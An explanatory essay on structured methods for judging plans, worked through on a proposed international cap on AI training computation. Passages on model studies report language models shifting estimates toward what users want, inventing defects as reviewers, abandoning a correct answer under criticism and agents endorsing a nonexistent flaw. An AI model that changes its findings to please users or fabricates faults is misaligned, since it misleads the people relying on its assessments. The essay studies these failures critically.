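A premortem has done better at improving a model's plans. In *SIMMER* (2026), GPT-5.4 went through a list of possible failures before writing each plan, which was then tested in a simulated world. Over 100 tasks, the plans had about 1.5 fewer failures each, and irreversible failures fell by about a third. In *InvThink* (2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues had models list the harms a reply might cause before writing it, which made the replies up to 32 per cent less harmful. Both results concern failures that could be defined in advance, like the army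 cadets' mistakes on their field course, whereas no simulator can run a treaty for ten years and count its failures.

### A devil's advocate in the chat

Lee and colleagues' model challenged human groups but barely changed their decisions. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on a task with a right answer. In this hidden-profile task, 138 groups of three strangers had to pool what they knew by text chat to pick the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 followed the conversation in two thirds of the groups. When it rated an intervention as useful enough, it summarised the discussion, prompted a quiet member, or argued for another candidate if the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no information about which candidate was best.

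With the model, 56.5 per cent of groups got the answer right, compared with 32.6 per cent without it. The rate was the same whether the model wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

The experiment can't show how much of this the devil's advocate contributed, because the model did all three jobs. A group also counted as right only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and groups with the model were far more likely to vote unanimously for some candidate. Some of the gain may therefore have come from persuading a third member to agree with two who were already right, whereas a devil's advocate is meant to challenge agreement. The private version's results are consistent with this, since it raised accuracy as much as the public one although its groups shared barely more of the hidden facts about the best candidate than groups without a model. Córdova and colleagues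 leave open whether such help would work when there is no decisive fact to find, as with most questions about the compute cap.

### Objections on request

Every fault-finding technique tells its user which way to argue, and models respond strongly to such instructions. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave 14 models invented price data for 50 hospitals, 18 of which had merged. They had built in a price rise that averaged about 4 per cent by the end of the period. They worded the request in three ways. The first asked the model to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, the second said that the user wanted to show that they do, and the third said that the user wanted to show that they do not.

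The study covered 2,160 responses, half of them on a copy of the data relabelled as data about shops. Many models' estimates moved towards the answer the user wanted. When the user wanted no effect, the estimates of Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 fell steeply. These four models were among the most accurate when the request was neutral, and more accurate models generally shifted more.

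One could object that "show that" is an instruction to make a case, and that following it is reasonable. Allen and Peterson answer that a helpful analyst may present a result kindly but should not change the number. They are right about estimates. But a premortem or a red team is meant to make a case, so a one-sided output is not a fault in the model, though reading it as an assessment would be a mistake.

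An old request can have the same effect without the user noticing. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed a sound business argument. It called the argument flawed in none of ten attempts without saved notes, but in all ten when it had notes left over from a student's request for harsh criticism. The notes also led it to call one move a straw man, though it had otherwise praised that move as wise.

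Models also invent faults when their task is to look for them. In *PatRe* (2026), models acting as patent examiners made up defects in valid applications. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewer rejected the correct answer to a geometry problem, 17, plausibly citing a known theorem, and the model that had solved the problem changed its answer to 7. The weakest reviewer in the same tests instead approved wrong work that was written in polished prose.

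Adding critics does not necessarily help. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 model agents unanimously endorsed a claim that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

Models find real faults that people miss. In *PRISM* (2026), one automated reviewer caught 64 per cent of the known critical flaws in a set of research papers, compared with 31 per cent for human reviews. At least 4 per cent of the flaws it raised were invalid, as were at least 16 per cent of those raised by another system. Reviewers can check such flaws against the paper, but weaknesses in a speculative proposal are harder to check. A model asked for weaknesses in the compute cap might list hidden clusters, better algorithms and exchange-rate losses in the inspectors' budget,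 all in the same confident tone.

A likelihood ratio shows how little the mere existence of an objection reveals. Suppose a model told to attack a plan produces a serious-sounding objection to 95 per cent of bad plans and 90 per cent of sound ones:

likelihood ratio = 0.95 / 0.90 ≈ 1.06

A drafter who thought the cap had an even chance of being a bad plan should raise that probability from 0.50 to 0.51. If a neutral request drew such an objection to 60 per cent of bad plans and 20 per cent of sound ones, the ratio would be 3 and she should raise the probability to 0.75. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for policy proposals. Until someone does, she should judge each objection by whether it is true and how much it matters.

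### What carries over to people

Two findings agree with the human evidence. Prompts about similar past cases showed the most promise, and combining several answers improved accuracy. This agreement mildly supports both findings, since models learned from human writing and may have inherited some human habits.

The tests can't show whether the techniques help people in the ways their supporters claim. A model doesn't risk angering a boss when it criticises a plan, and it can take in a long document at once without a table. Models' training data probably also covered ACH, so they may use parts of it even in the version of the test without it. Allen and Peterson make no claim about human thinking, and note that a model's biases come from training that its developers could change.

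The number of runs can also make a test's sample look larger than it is. Running one model a thousand times is more like questioning one person repeatedly than questioning a thousand people, so the effective sample in Zhong and colleagues' test is closer to fifteen subjects than to fifteen thousand.

### Judging a policy with a model's help

Allen and Peterson recommend putting the same question in neutral, confirming and disconfirming forms. A drafter could ask a model whether inspectors would catch a secret training run, then ask for the strongest arguments that they would and that they would not. If the model's probability changes with the wording, she should ignore the probability and keep the arguments. She should also write down her own estimate before asking, and use a fresh session with no saved notes.

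Breaking the judgment into parts may reduce the effect of wording. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) found that doing so roughly halved how often irrelevant cues, such as an authority's opinion, flipped a typical model's verdict. Seven of nine models improved, but GPT-5.2's flip rate rose from 3.7 to 6.2 per cent. A drafter would therefore have to test the model she uses.

A model can also fill in the ACH table, which is the tedious part of the technique. *GroundWork* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model does this for two opposed five-year judgments about dependence on China for magnets. Most of the evidence fit both judgments, and the answer depended on how fast other countries could expand processing and manufacturing. This is a single example chosen by the tool's developers. Still, it is useful to learn that the evidence doesn't separate the hypotheses, and an analyst can check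 that finding row by row. She should also ask to see every hypothesis the model considered, since its final answer may leave some out.

The drafter can test how readily her model finds fatal weaknesses by giving it the same attacking prompt for an agreement that worked, with the names and subject disguised. If it lists just as many, the number it listed for the cap is not evidence about whether the cap would work. The model may recognise the agreement despite the disguise, so it would be better to try several.

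## Which methods suit a proposal with no precedent: one case worked through

Nobody has tested these techniques on a policy like the compute cap, so anyone judging one has to choose methods by how well they worked on other problems. Suppose five drafters have a month to judge the cap. Their probabilities and scores are invented to show the arithmetic.

The cap resembles real proposals. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would ban the development of AI systems above a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, check compliance by tracking AI chips, and stop dangerous research. *Summary* (2026), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the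 current draft's limits. Training runs above 10²² floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) would need monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The rules would cover any cluster with the capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

### What a SWOT grid and an ACH table leave open

The drafters begin with a SWOT grid, which takes them twenty minutes.

| Box | Entries |
|---|---|
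| Strengths | The largest training runs need big clusters that inspectors can visit. Inspections could start without new technology. |
| Weaknesses | Inspectors need access to data centres. They can't easily tell harmless from dangerous uses of the same chips. |
| Opportunities | Governments have run inspections under arms control treaties. The leading chip states fear each other's progress. |
| Threats | A leading state stays out. Developers learn to train dangerous models with less computation. |

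The first entry under weaknesses and the second under strengths come from a single finding. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), physical inspections could start immediately but require access to data centres. The grid puts the two halves in opposite boxes and gives the drafters no way to weigh them against each other. The trouble with telling harmless from dangerous uses is one that a supporter of a treaty concedes in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

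MIRI's 16-chip threshold would be hard to classify. By MIRI's figures, 16 H100s have the capacity of roughly 50 to 160 ordinary PCs. A threshold that low makes it hard to hide a large run by splitting it among small sites, but it also gives inspectors far more sites to watch. The drafters now have eight plausible statements but still don't know whether inspections would work.

An ACH table needs a narrower question, so the question here is what one leading state will do. In the table, C marks evidence that is consistent with a hypothesis and I marks evidence that is inconsistent.

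| Evidence | Joins and complies | Joins and cheats | Stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its leader publicly welcomes the cap | C | C | C |
| It sends engineers to the talks on inspection | C | C | I |
| It demands 60 days' notice of any visit | I | C | C |
| It is building a large cluster at a military site | I | C | C |

The first row doesn't help distinguish between compliance, staying out and cheating, so the drafters delete it. Compliance then has two minuses, staying out has one and cheating has none, so cheating ranks first. But a state that means to cheat could do almost anything in the table, and honest states also guard their military sites and dislike surprise visits.

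Suppose an honest state would do each of the last two things half the time and a cheating state would do each 80 per cent of the time. Seeing both multiplies the odds of cheating by 1.6 × 1.6, or about 2.6. If the drafters had thought compliance four times as likely as cheating, compliance would still be about one and a half times as likely.

They do learn that the notice period is worth raising at the talks, because an honest state has less reason than a cheating one to refuse a shorter period. The table doesn't help them judge whether inspectors would catch a cheating state, or whether the cap would be worth having if they did.

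### Sorting the claims

"The cap is a good idea" combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence, so the drafters separate them.

| Claim | Kind of question | How to work on it |
|---|---|---|
| The leading chip states will accept the limit and the inspections within five years | Forecast | Give probabilities and score them when the time is up |
| States will keep admitting inspectors when relations worsen | Analogy | See how arms control inspections fared in past crises |
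| A developer can't spread one large run over many small sites | Technical | Ask engineers, or pay them to try |
| Models trained under the limit will be much less dangerous than models trained above it | Technical | Test new models on both sides of the limit as they appear |
| The added safety is worth the intrusion and the benefits forgone | Value | Have each person state the weights he or she uses |

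Engineers might answer the third question in a few weeks, but evidence about chips can't answer the fifth. Sorting the questions also stops the drafters from mistaking a disagreement about values for one about facts, which is easy to do when everyone in a meeting is arguing for or against the same document.

A forecast also needs a comparison. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that knowing an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular action would change that chance. The drafters therefore ask how dangerous AI would be with the cap and without it.

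### Starting figures from reference classes

A forecaster can start from the record of comparable past cases, called the reference class. People who know a project well often forecast less accurately than they would by relying on that record. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the scientists in charge of trials gave their own trials an average 72 per cent chance of closing on time, and 13 per cent did. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.52, while giving every trial the base rate would have scored 0.14. They also did worse than the base rate when forecasting whether trials would recruit enough patients (0.38 against 0.26).

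The scientists had moderate skill at telling which trials would achieve their main result, even though the probabilities they gave were too high overall. That suggests starting from the base rate and then adjusting for the details of the case.

Familiarity can make the adjustment too large. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that experts were more overconfident about studies they knew better, possibly because they focused on what was special about each one. The people drafting the compute cap know its details best, so they may make the same mistake.

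Even a project that is the first of its kind can have parts with a long record. *STEP*, an article about a British programme to build a prototype fusion power plant, cites the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's argument for using reference classes to forecast cost and schedule. The cap's drafters can likewise compare the inspectorate's budget and opening date with those of other international bodies.

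Whether states will join is harder to estimate. Suppose the leading powers all joined two of ten comparable arms control treaties and six of ten environmental ones. The starting estimate is then 0.2 or 0.6, depending on which class of treaties we use, and critics of the method object that this choice determines the answer. They are right that the record doesn't show which class to use. But neither class supports 0.9, and a drafter who prefers 0.6 has to explain why limiting AI is more like limiting pollution than limiting missiles.

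The drafters decide that arms control is the closer match. Each then privately writes down the probability that the cap would make AI less dangerous overall, before anyone has described how the cap might fail. The median guess is 0.25.

### The premortem and the opponents

The drafters next run a silent premortem, a method that produced better lists of risks than brainstorming in one trial. They imagine that the cap has collapsed, write down possible causes for ten minutes without talking, and merge their lists into nine. They then match each cause to one of their claims.

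One cause of failure matches none of the claims. A drafter has written that developers obeyed the limit on training but got dangerous results anyway by running permitted models on far more chips. The group had assumed, without noticing, that limiting training would also limit what people can do with trained models, so they add that assumption to the list of technical claims. A cause that matches no claim is useful because it points to a step missing from the argument for the plan.

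The three most serious causes go to people who really oppose the cap, because sincere dissent made groups think more than role-played dissent did. An engineer who calls the cap unworkable takes small sites, a diplomat from a sceptical government takes the inspectors' access, and a safety researcher who considers the limit far too high takes models trained just below it. Each writes the strongest objection they can and names a fact that would weaken it.

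Suppose the engineer reports that splitting a run among eight small sites would make it only a fifth slower. If other engineers agree, the drafters have to lower the reporting threshold or justify keeping it where it is.

For plans to cheat, which no opponent will describe, the drafters use role-play over several rounds.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

The IDEA protocol is a procedure for getting numbers from a group without making its members agree. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

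1. Each person studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence that the truth lies within the range, with written reasons.
2. A facilitator shows the group the estimates, and the members discuss their reasons and what the question means.
3. Each person privately estimates again.
4. The organiser combines the second estimates arithmetically.

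Groups can also combine estimates by talking until everyone accepts one figure, an option that *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* describes. IDEA combines the estimates arithmetically, so experts don't have to agree. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which adapts the protocol to AI, notes that experts need not even change their first answers.

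Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the protocol on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of a harmful starfish at one reef. They randomly assigned 76 people to eight groups and scored the estimates once the monitoring data came in. In the first round, the median individual had an error score of 0.042, where 0 is perfect, and the median group, with its members' estimates pooled, scored 0.032. Discussion lowered the median group's score to 0.027, a smaller improvement than pooling had produced.

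Of the 44 people who changed a best guess, 36 became more accurate, and some of the largest corrections came from clearing up what a question meant. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who would do well. The drafters therefore have some reason to choose five people who differ from one another rather than the five most eminent.

In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023), 25 participants in five groups judged whether 25 published findings in the social and behavioural sciences would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The average judgment was on the right side of 50 per cent for 84 per cent of the findings. Discussion lowered the average Brier score by 0.03. It improved 254 individual judgments, worsened 121 and left 250 unchanged.

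Neither study had a comparison group that revised its estimates without discussion, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering the estimates. Both used questions whose answers would be available within a short time. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA to score emerging issues in a field with much less data, but nobody can check those scores in the same way.

The protocol can be slow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 estimates from each expert for one model of ransomware attacks, which took weeks or months. The drafters need only a few estimates and can work remotely, which *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* allows.

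They estimate three probabilities: that the leading states join, that inspectors find breaches in time if those states have joined, and that the cap reduces danger if both of these happen.

| Drafter | States join, first estimate | States join, second estimate | Breaches found, if they join | Danger falls, if both happen | Product of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.084 |
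| B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.063 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.105 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.072 |
| Median | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

Drafter E began at 0.70 because she took "join" to mean signing the agreement, while the others took it to mean accepting inspectors. Her estimate raised the first-round average to 0.33 but left the median at 0.25, which is the reason for using the median in a group this small. But the reef study averaged its estimates, and there is no evidence here that the median would have done better.

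The drafters' estimates of the probability that states will join differ by a factor of three, but the products in the last column all lie between 0.06 and 0.11, because drafters who are optimistic about one stage are pessimistic about another. If they need only the product, they can stop trying to settle who is right about each stage.

### Why 0.09 and 0.25 can both be reasonable

Multiplying the three medians gives the probability that the cap works as its drafters intend:

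0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09

(This differs slightly from the median of the five products, because the median drafter changes from one stage to the next.) The overall guess was 0.25, nearly three times as high. The guess is still worth keeping alongside the calculation, because the product covers one route to a safer world and the guess was supposed to cover all of them.

The drafters add the routes to reduced danger that they left out. If the leading states join but inspectors miss breaches, danger could still fall because most developers obey the law. If a leading state stays out, limits elsewhere could still slow the race.

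| Route to less danger | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| States join, breaches found in time, danger falls | 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.090 |
| States join, breaches missed, danger falls anyway | 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.024 |
| A leading state stays out, danger falls anyway | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.070 |
| Total | | 0.184 |

The routes don't overlap, so their probabilities can be added. To explain the rest of the gap, the drafters look for changes that would bring the total to 0.25. They could raise the probability that danger falls when a leading state stays out from 0.1 to 0.19, or raise the probability that states join from 0.3 to 0.54. The total should rise if someone can defend either change, but nobody can, so they lower their overall guess to 0.18.

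Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the underlying mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2 per cent chance. Six stages at even odds multiply to about that figure. By late March Trump had passed four, and even odds on the remaining two would have given him a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets gave him 75 per cent (*multiple stage fallacy*).

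Each stage needs a probability conditional on the earlier ones succeeding, and people adjust too little when they only imagine that success. Leading states that had accepted inspectors would probably be more afraid of AI, or more trusting of one another, than they are today. A drafter who pictured today's governments might give the last two stages 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.6 and 0.5, which would lower her overall probability from 0.09 to 0.036.

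Sceptics can also lower the product of the probabilities by dividing the plan into more stages. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, accepts this danger but defends the method, which he had used to decide whether to pay for cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival. He wanted the answer to be yes, and before he started he set the probability that would persuade him, so he had no motive to add stages. He thinks the method makes people consider each step and protects them from excessive optimism.

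*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains the opposite error, which is just as easy to make. A supporter of the cap who thought of ten more routes to success and gave each a probability of 0.03 would add 0.30 to the total, much as scenario writing inflated experts' forecasts. One check is to estimate the probability of failure separately, from the premortem's causes and the reference class, and see whether the probabilities of success and failure add up to 1.

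How much the estimated probability of success matters depends on how people value the cap's benefit relative to its cost. If the cost is the same whether or not the cap works, the cap is worth having when its benefit, if it works, exceeds the cost divided by the probability of success. At a probability of 0.25 the benefit must be more than 4 times the cost, at 0.18 about 5.6 times, and at 0.09 about 11 times. A drafter who puts the benefit at 20 times the cost should support the cap at any of these probabilities, and one who puts it at twice the cost should reject it at all of them. The choice among these probabilities changes the decision only for people who put the benefit between 4 and about 11 times the cost, so only they have a reason to keep arguing about it.

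### Assumptions to watch

Assumption-based planning starts from a finished plan and asks what would break it. The method comes from RAND. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describes five steps:

1. List the plan's assumptions, including the ones nobody stated.
2. Pick out those that are load-bearing, meaning the plan fails without them, and that some plausible event could break.
3. For each, choose signposts, which are events that would show the assumption is failing.
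4. Choose shaping actions, which make it less likely to fail.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

For the compute cap, three assumptions pass the second step.

| Load-bearing assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large runs need large clusters | Developers train a leading model across many small sites | Register small clusters too | Prepare to track chip sales |
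| Inspectors keep their access | A state postpones two visits in a row | Tie access to trade in chips | Develop chips that report their location |
| Danger depends on the amount of computation used in training | A model trained under the limit shows a dangerous capability | Keep the most dangerous research secret | Let the inspectorate lower the limit quickly |

Signposts are events that should change the drafters' verdict by an amount they decide in advance. For example, if a model trained under the limit shows a dangerous capability, they might cut the probability of the last stage from 0.5 to 0.1, which cuts that of the main route from 0.09 to 0.018. Writing this down beforehand makes the event harder to explain away.

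Sarma and colleagues also recommend concrete triggers for revising plans, including AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, the drafters' view of what a permitted model can do would probably be out of date.

Assumption-based planning doesn't estimate whether a plan will succeed, and Dewar writes that the likelihood of success does not drive the method. In *Beyond ABP as a post-planning tool*, Dewar (2009) calls its niche of testing and improving existing plans relatively narrow. His case for it rests on experience with planners, which has the same weakness as the practitioners' defence of the other techniques. The method also can't protect against an assumption that nobody lists. If the group had skipped the premortem, its orphaned cause, the permitted models running on more chips, would have been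 missing from the table.

### Choosing when the probabilities are poor

Some analysts would say the drafters have taken 0.18 too seriously. Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making around the turn of the century for questions on which nobody can defend a single set of probabilities. They look for an option that does tolerably well across many possible futures, rather than the one that is best under the most likely forecast. In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) defend the similar rule of deciding what outcome would be good enough, then picking the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances.

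The full method uses a computer model. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, describe a climate study that compared a carbon tax, technology subsidies and a combination of the two across 1,611 simulated futures. The combination performed best unless the chances of severe climate damage or of market failures were small. Nobody has a comparable model of how computation leads to danger, so the drafters instead score each option out of ten in three futures. Regret is the gap between an option's score and the best score in the same future.

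| Option | Danger grows, inspections work | Danger grows, inspections fail | Danger stays low | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cap at once | 10 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Staged cap | 8 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| No cap | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |

If the drafters will tolerate a regret of up to 3, the staged cap is acceptable in all three futures, while each of the other options is acceptable in only two. Drafters could therefore accept the cap without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that methods of this kind can repair broken communication among experts, decision-makers and the public.

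One of two difficulties the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad raise is that counting futures may implicitly assign them probabilities. Suppose the drafters split "danger stays low" into three versions, one for each reason it might happen. No cap is now acceptable in four futures of five and the full cap in only two, although nobody has learned anything new. Mogensen and Thorstad think this objection may have an answer, but the drafters have to notice that their choice of futures acts as a set of weights.

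The other difficulty is justifying an option that is only good enough. If the first future has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the full cap averages 8.5 and the staged cap 7.4, so a drafter confident of those figures should prefer the full cap. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest defending the good-enough option by analogy with approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they find acceptable. The candidate acceptable to the most voters wins, even if it is nobody's favourite.

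They also observe that the method has almost no track record on long-term policy, because the results of decisions made with it aren't known yet. There is some evidence of how it affects choices. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, asked participants to choose a strategy for managing a fishery. Those who worked with scenarios chose robust strategies significantly more often than those who worked with forecasts, mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This shows that the tool changes decisions in the direction its designers want, but not whether those decisions would have been better for the fish or the fishermen.

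### Adopting the cap in stages

The staged cap did well in the table partly because it lets governments change course. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends regulation that governments can introduce early, scale up, and adjust as conditions change. States could first register large clusters, then hold trial inspections, and only then enforce the cap. The monitoring threshold in MIRI's draft, which is a hundred times lower than the threshold for its outright ban, would be a natural first stage.

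Stages also create the data that the proposal lacks. Suppose the full cap costs 10 units and is worth 40 if it works. With a 0.18 chance of working, it loses 2.8 units on average:

0.18 × 40 − 10 = −2.8

Now suppose that a round of trial inspections costs 1 unit and has a 0.4 chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the cap's chance of working rises to 0.4. If it fails, the chance drops to about 0.03 and governments abandon the plan. The average result is a gain:

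0.4 × (0.4 × 40 − 10) − 1 = 1.4

The calculation leaves out the benefit lost by waiting. If the trial delays the cap long enough to lose a quarter of its benefit, the 40 becomes 30 and the result is −0.2, so the trial is no longer worth holding. Sarma and colleagues note that some credible forecasters expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years, which would leave little time for stages. A reversible agreement is also easy for any signatory to leave, and a state that expects others to leave has less reason to join.

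### Matching methods to purposes

The table below omits SWOT because another method does each of these tasks better. It includes ACH for its layout, but without its count of minuses.

| Purpose | Methods that fit | Evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Silent premortem, then sincere opponents; assumption-based planning once a draft exists | Trials of premortems and of real dissent; planners' experience for assumption-based planning | The number of failures found doesn't show how likely failure is |
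| Estimating probabilities | Reference classes, then separate estimates, discussion and a second estimate, combined by the median | Scored gains on questions with early answers | Classes may disagree, and the most important forecasts can't be scored for years |
| Predicting reactions | Role-play over several rounds | More accurate than unaided experts on a few disguised conflicts | Players must guess what a secretive government wants |
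| Settling values | Stated weights and break-even ratios; robust decision making where people can't agree on the future | One experiment in which scenarios led people to choose robust options | People can see where they differ and still differ |
| Recording reasons | An ACH-style table; the written reasons from IDEA; a list of assumptions with signposts | ACH users judged better which evidence was useful | A clear record can lead to a wrong forecast |
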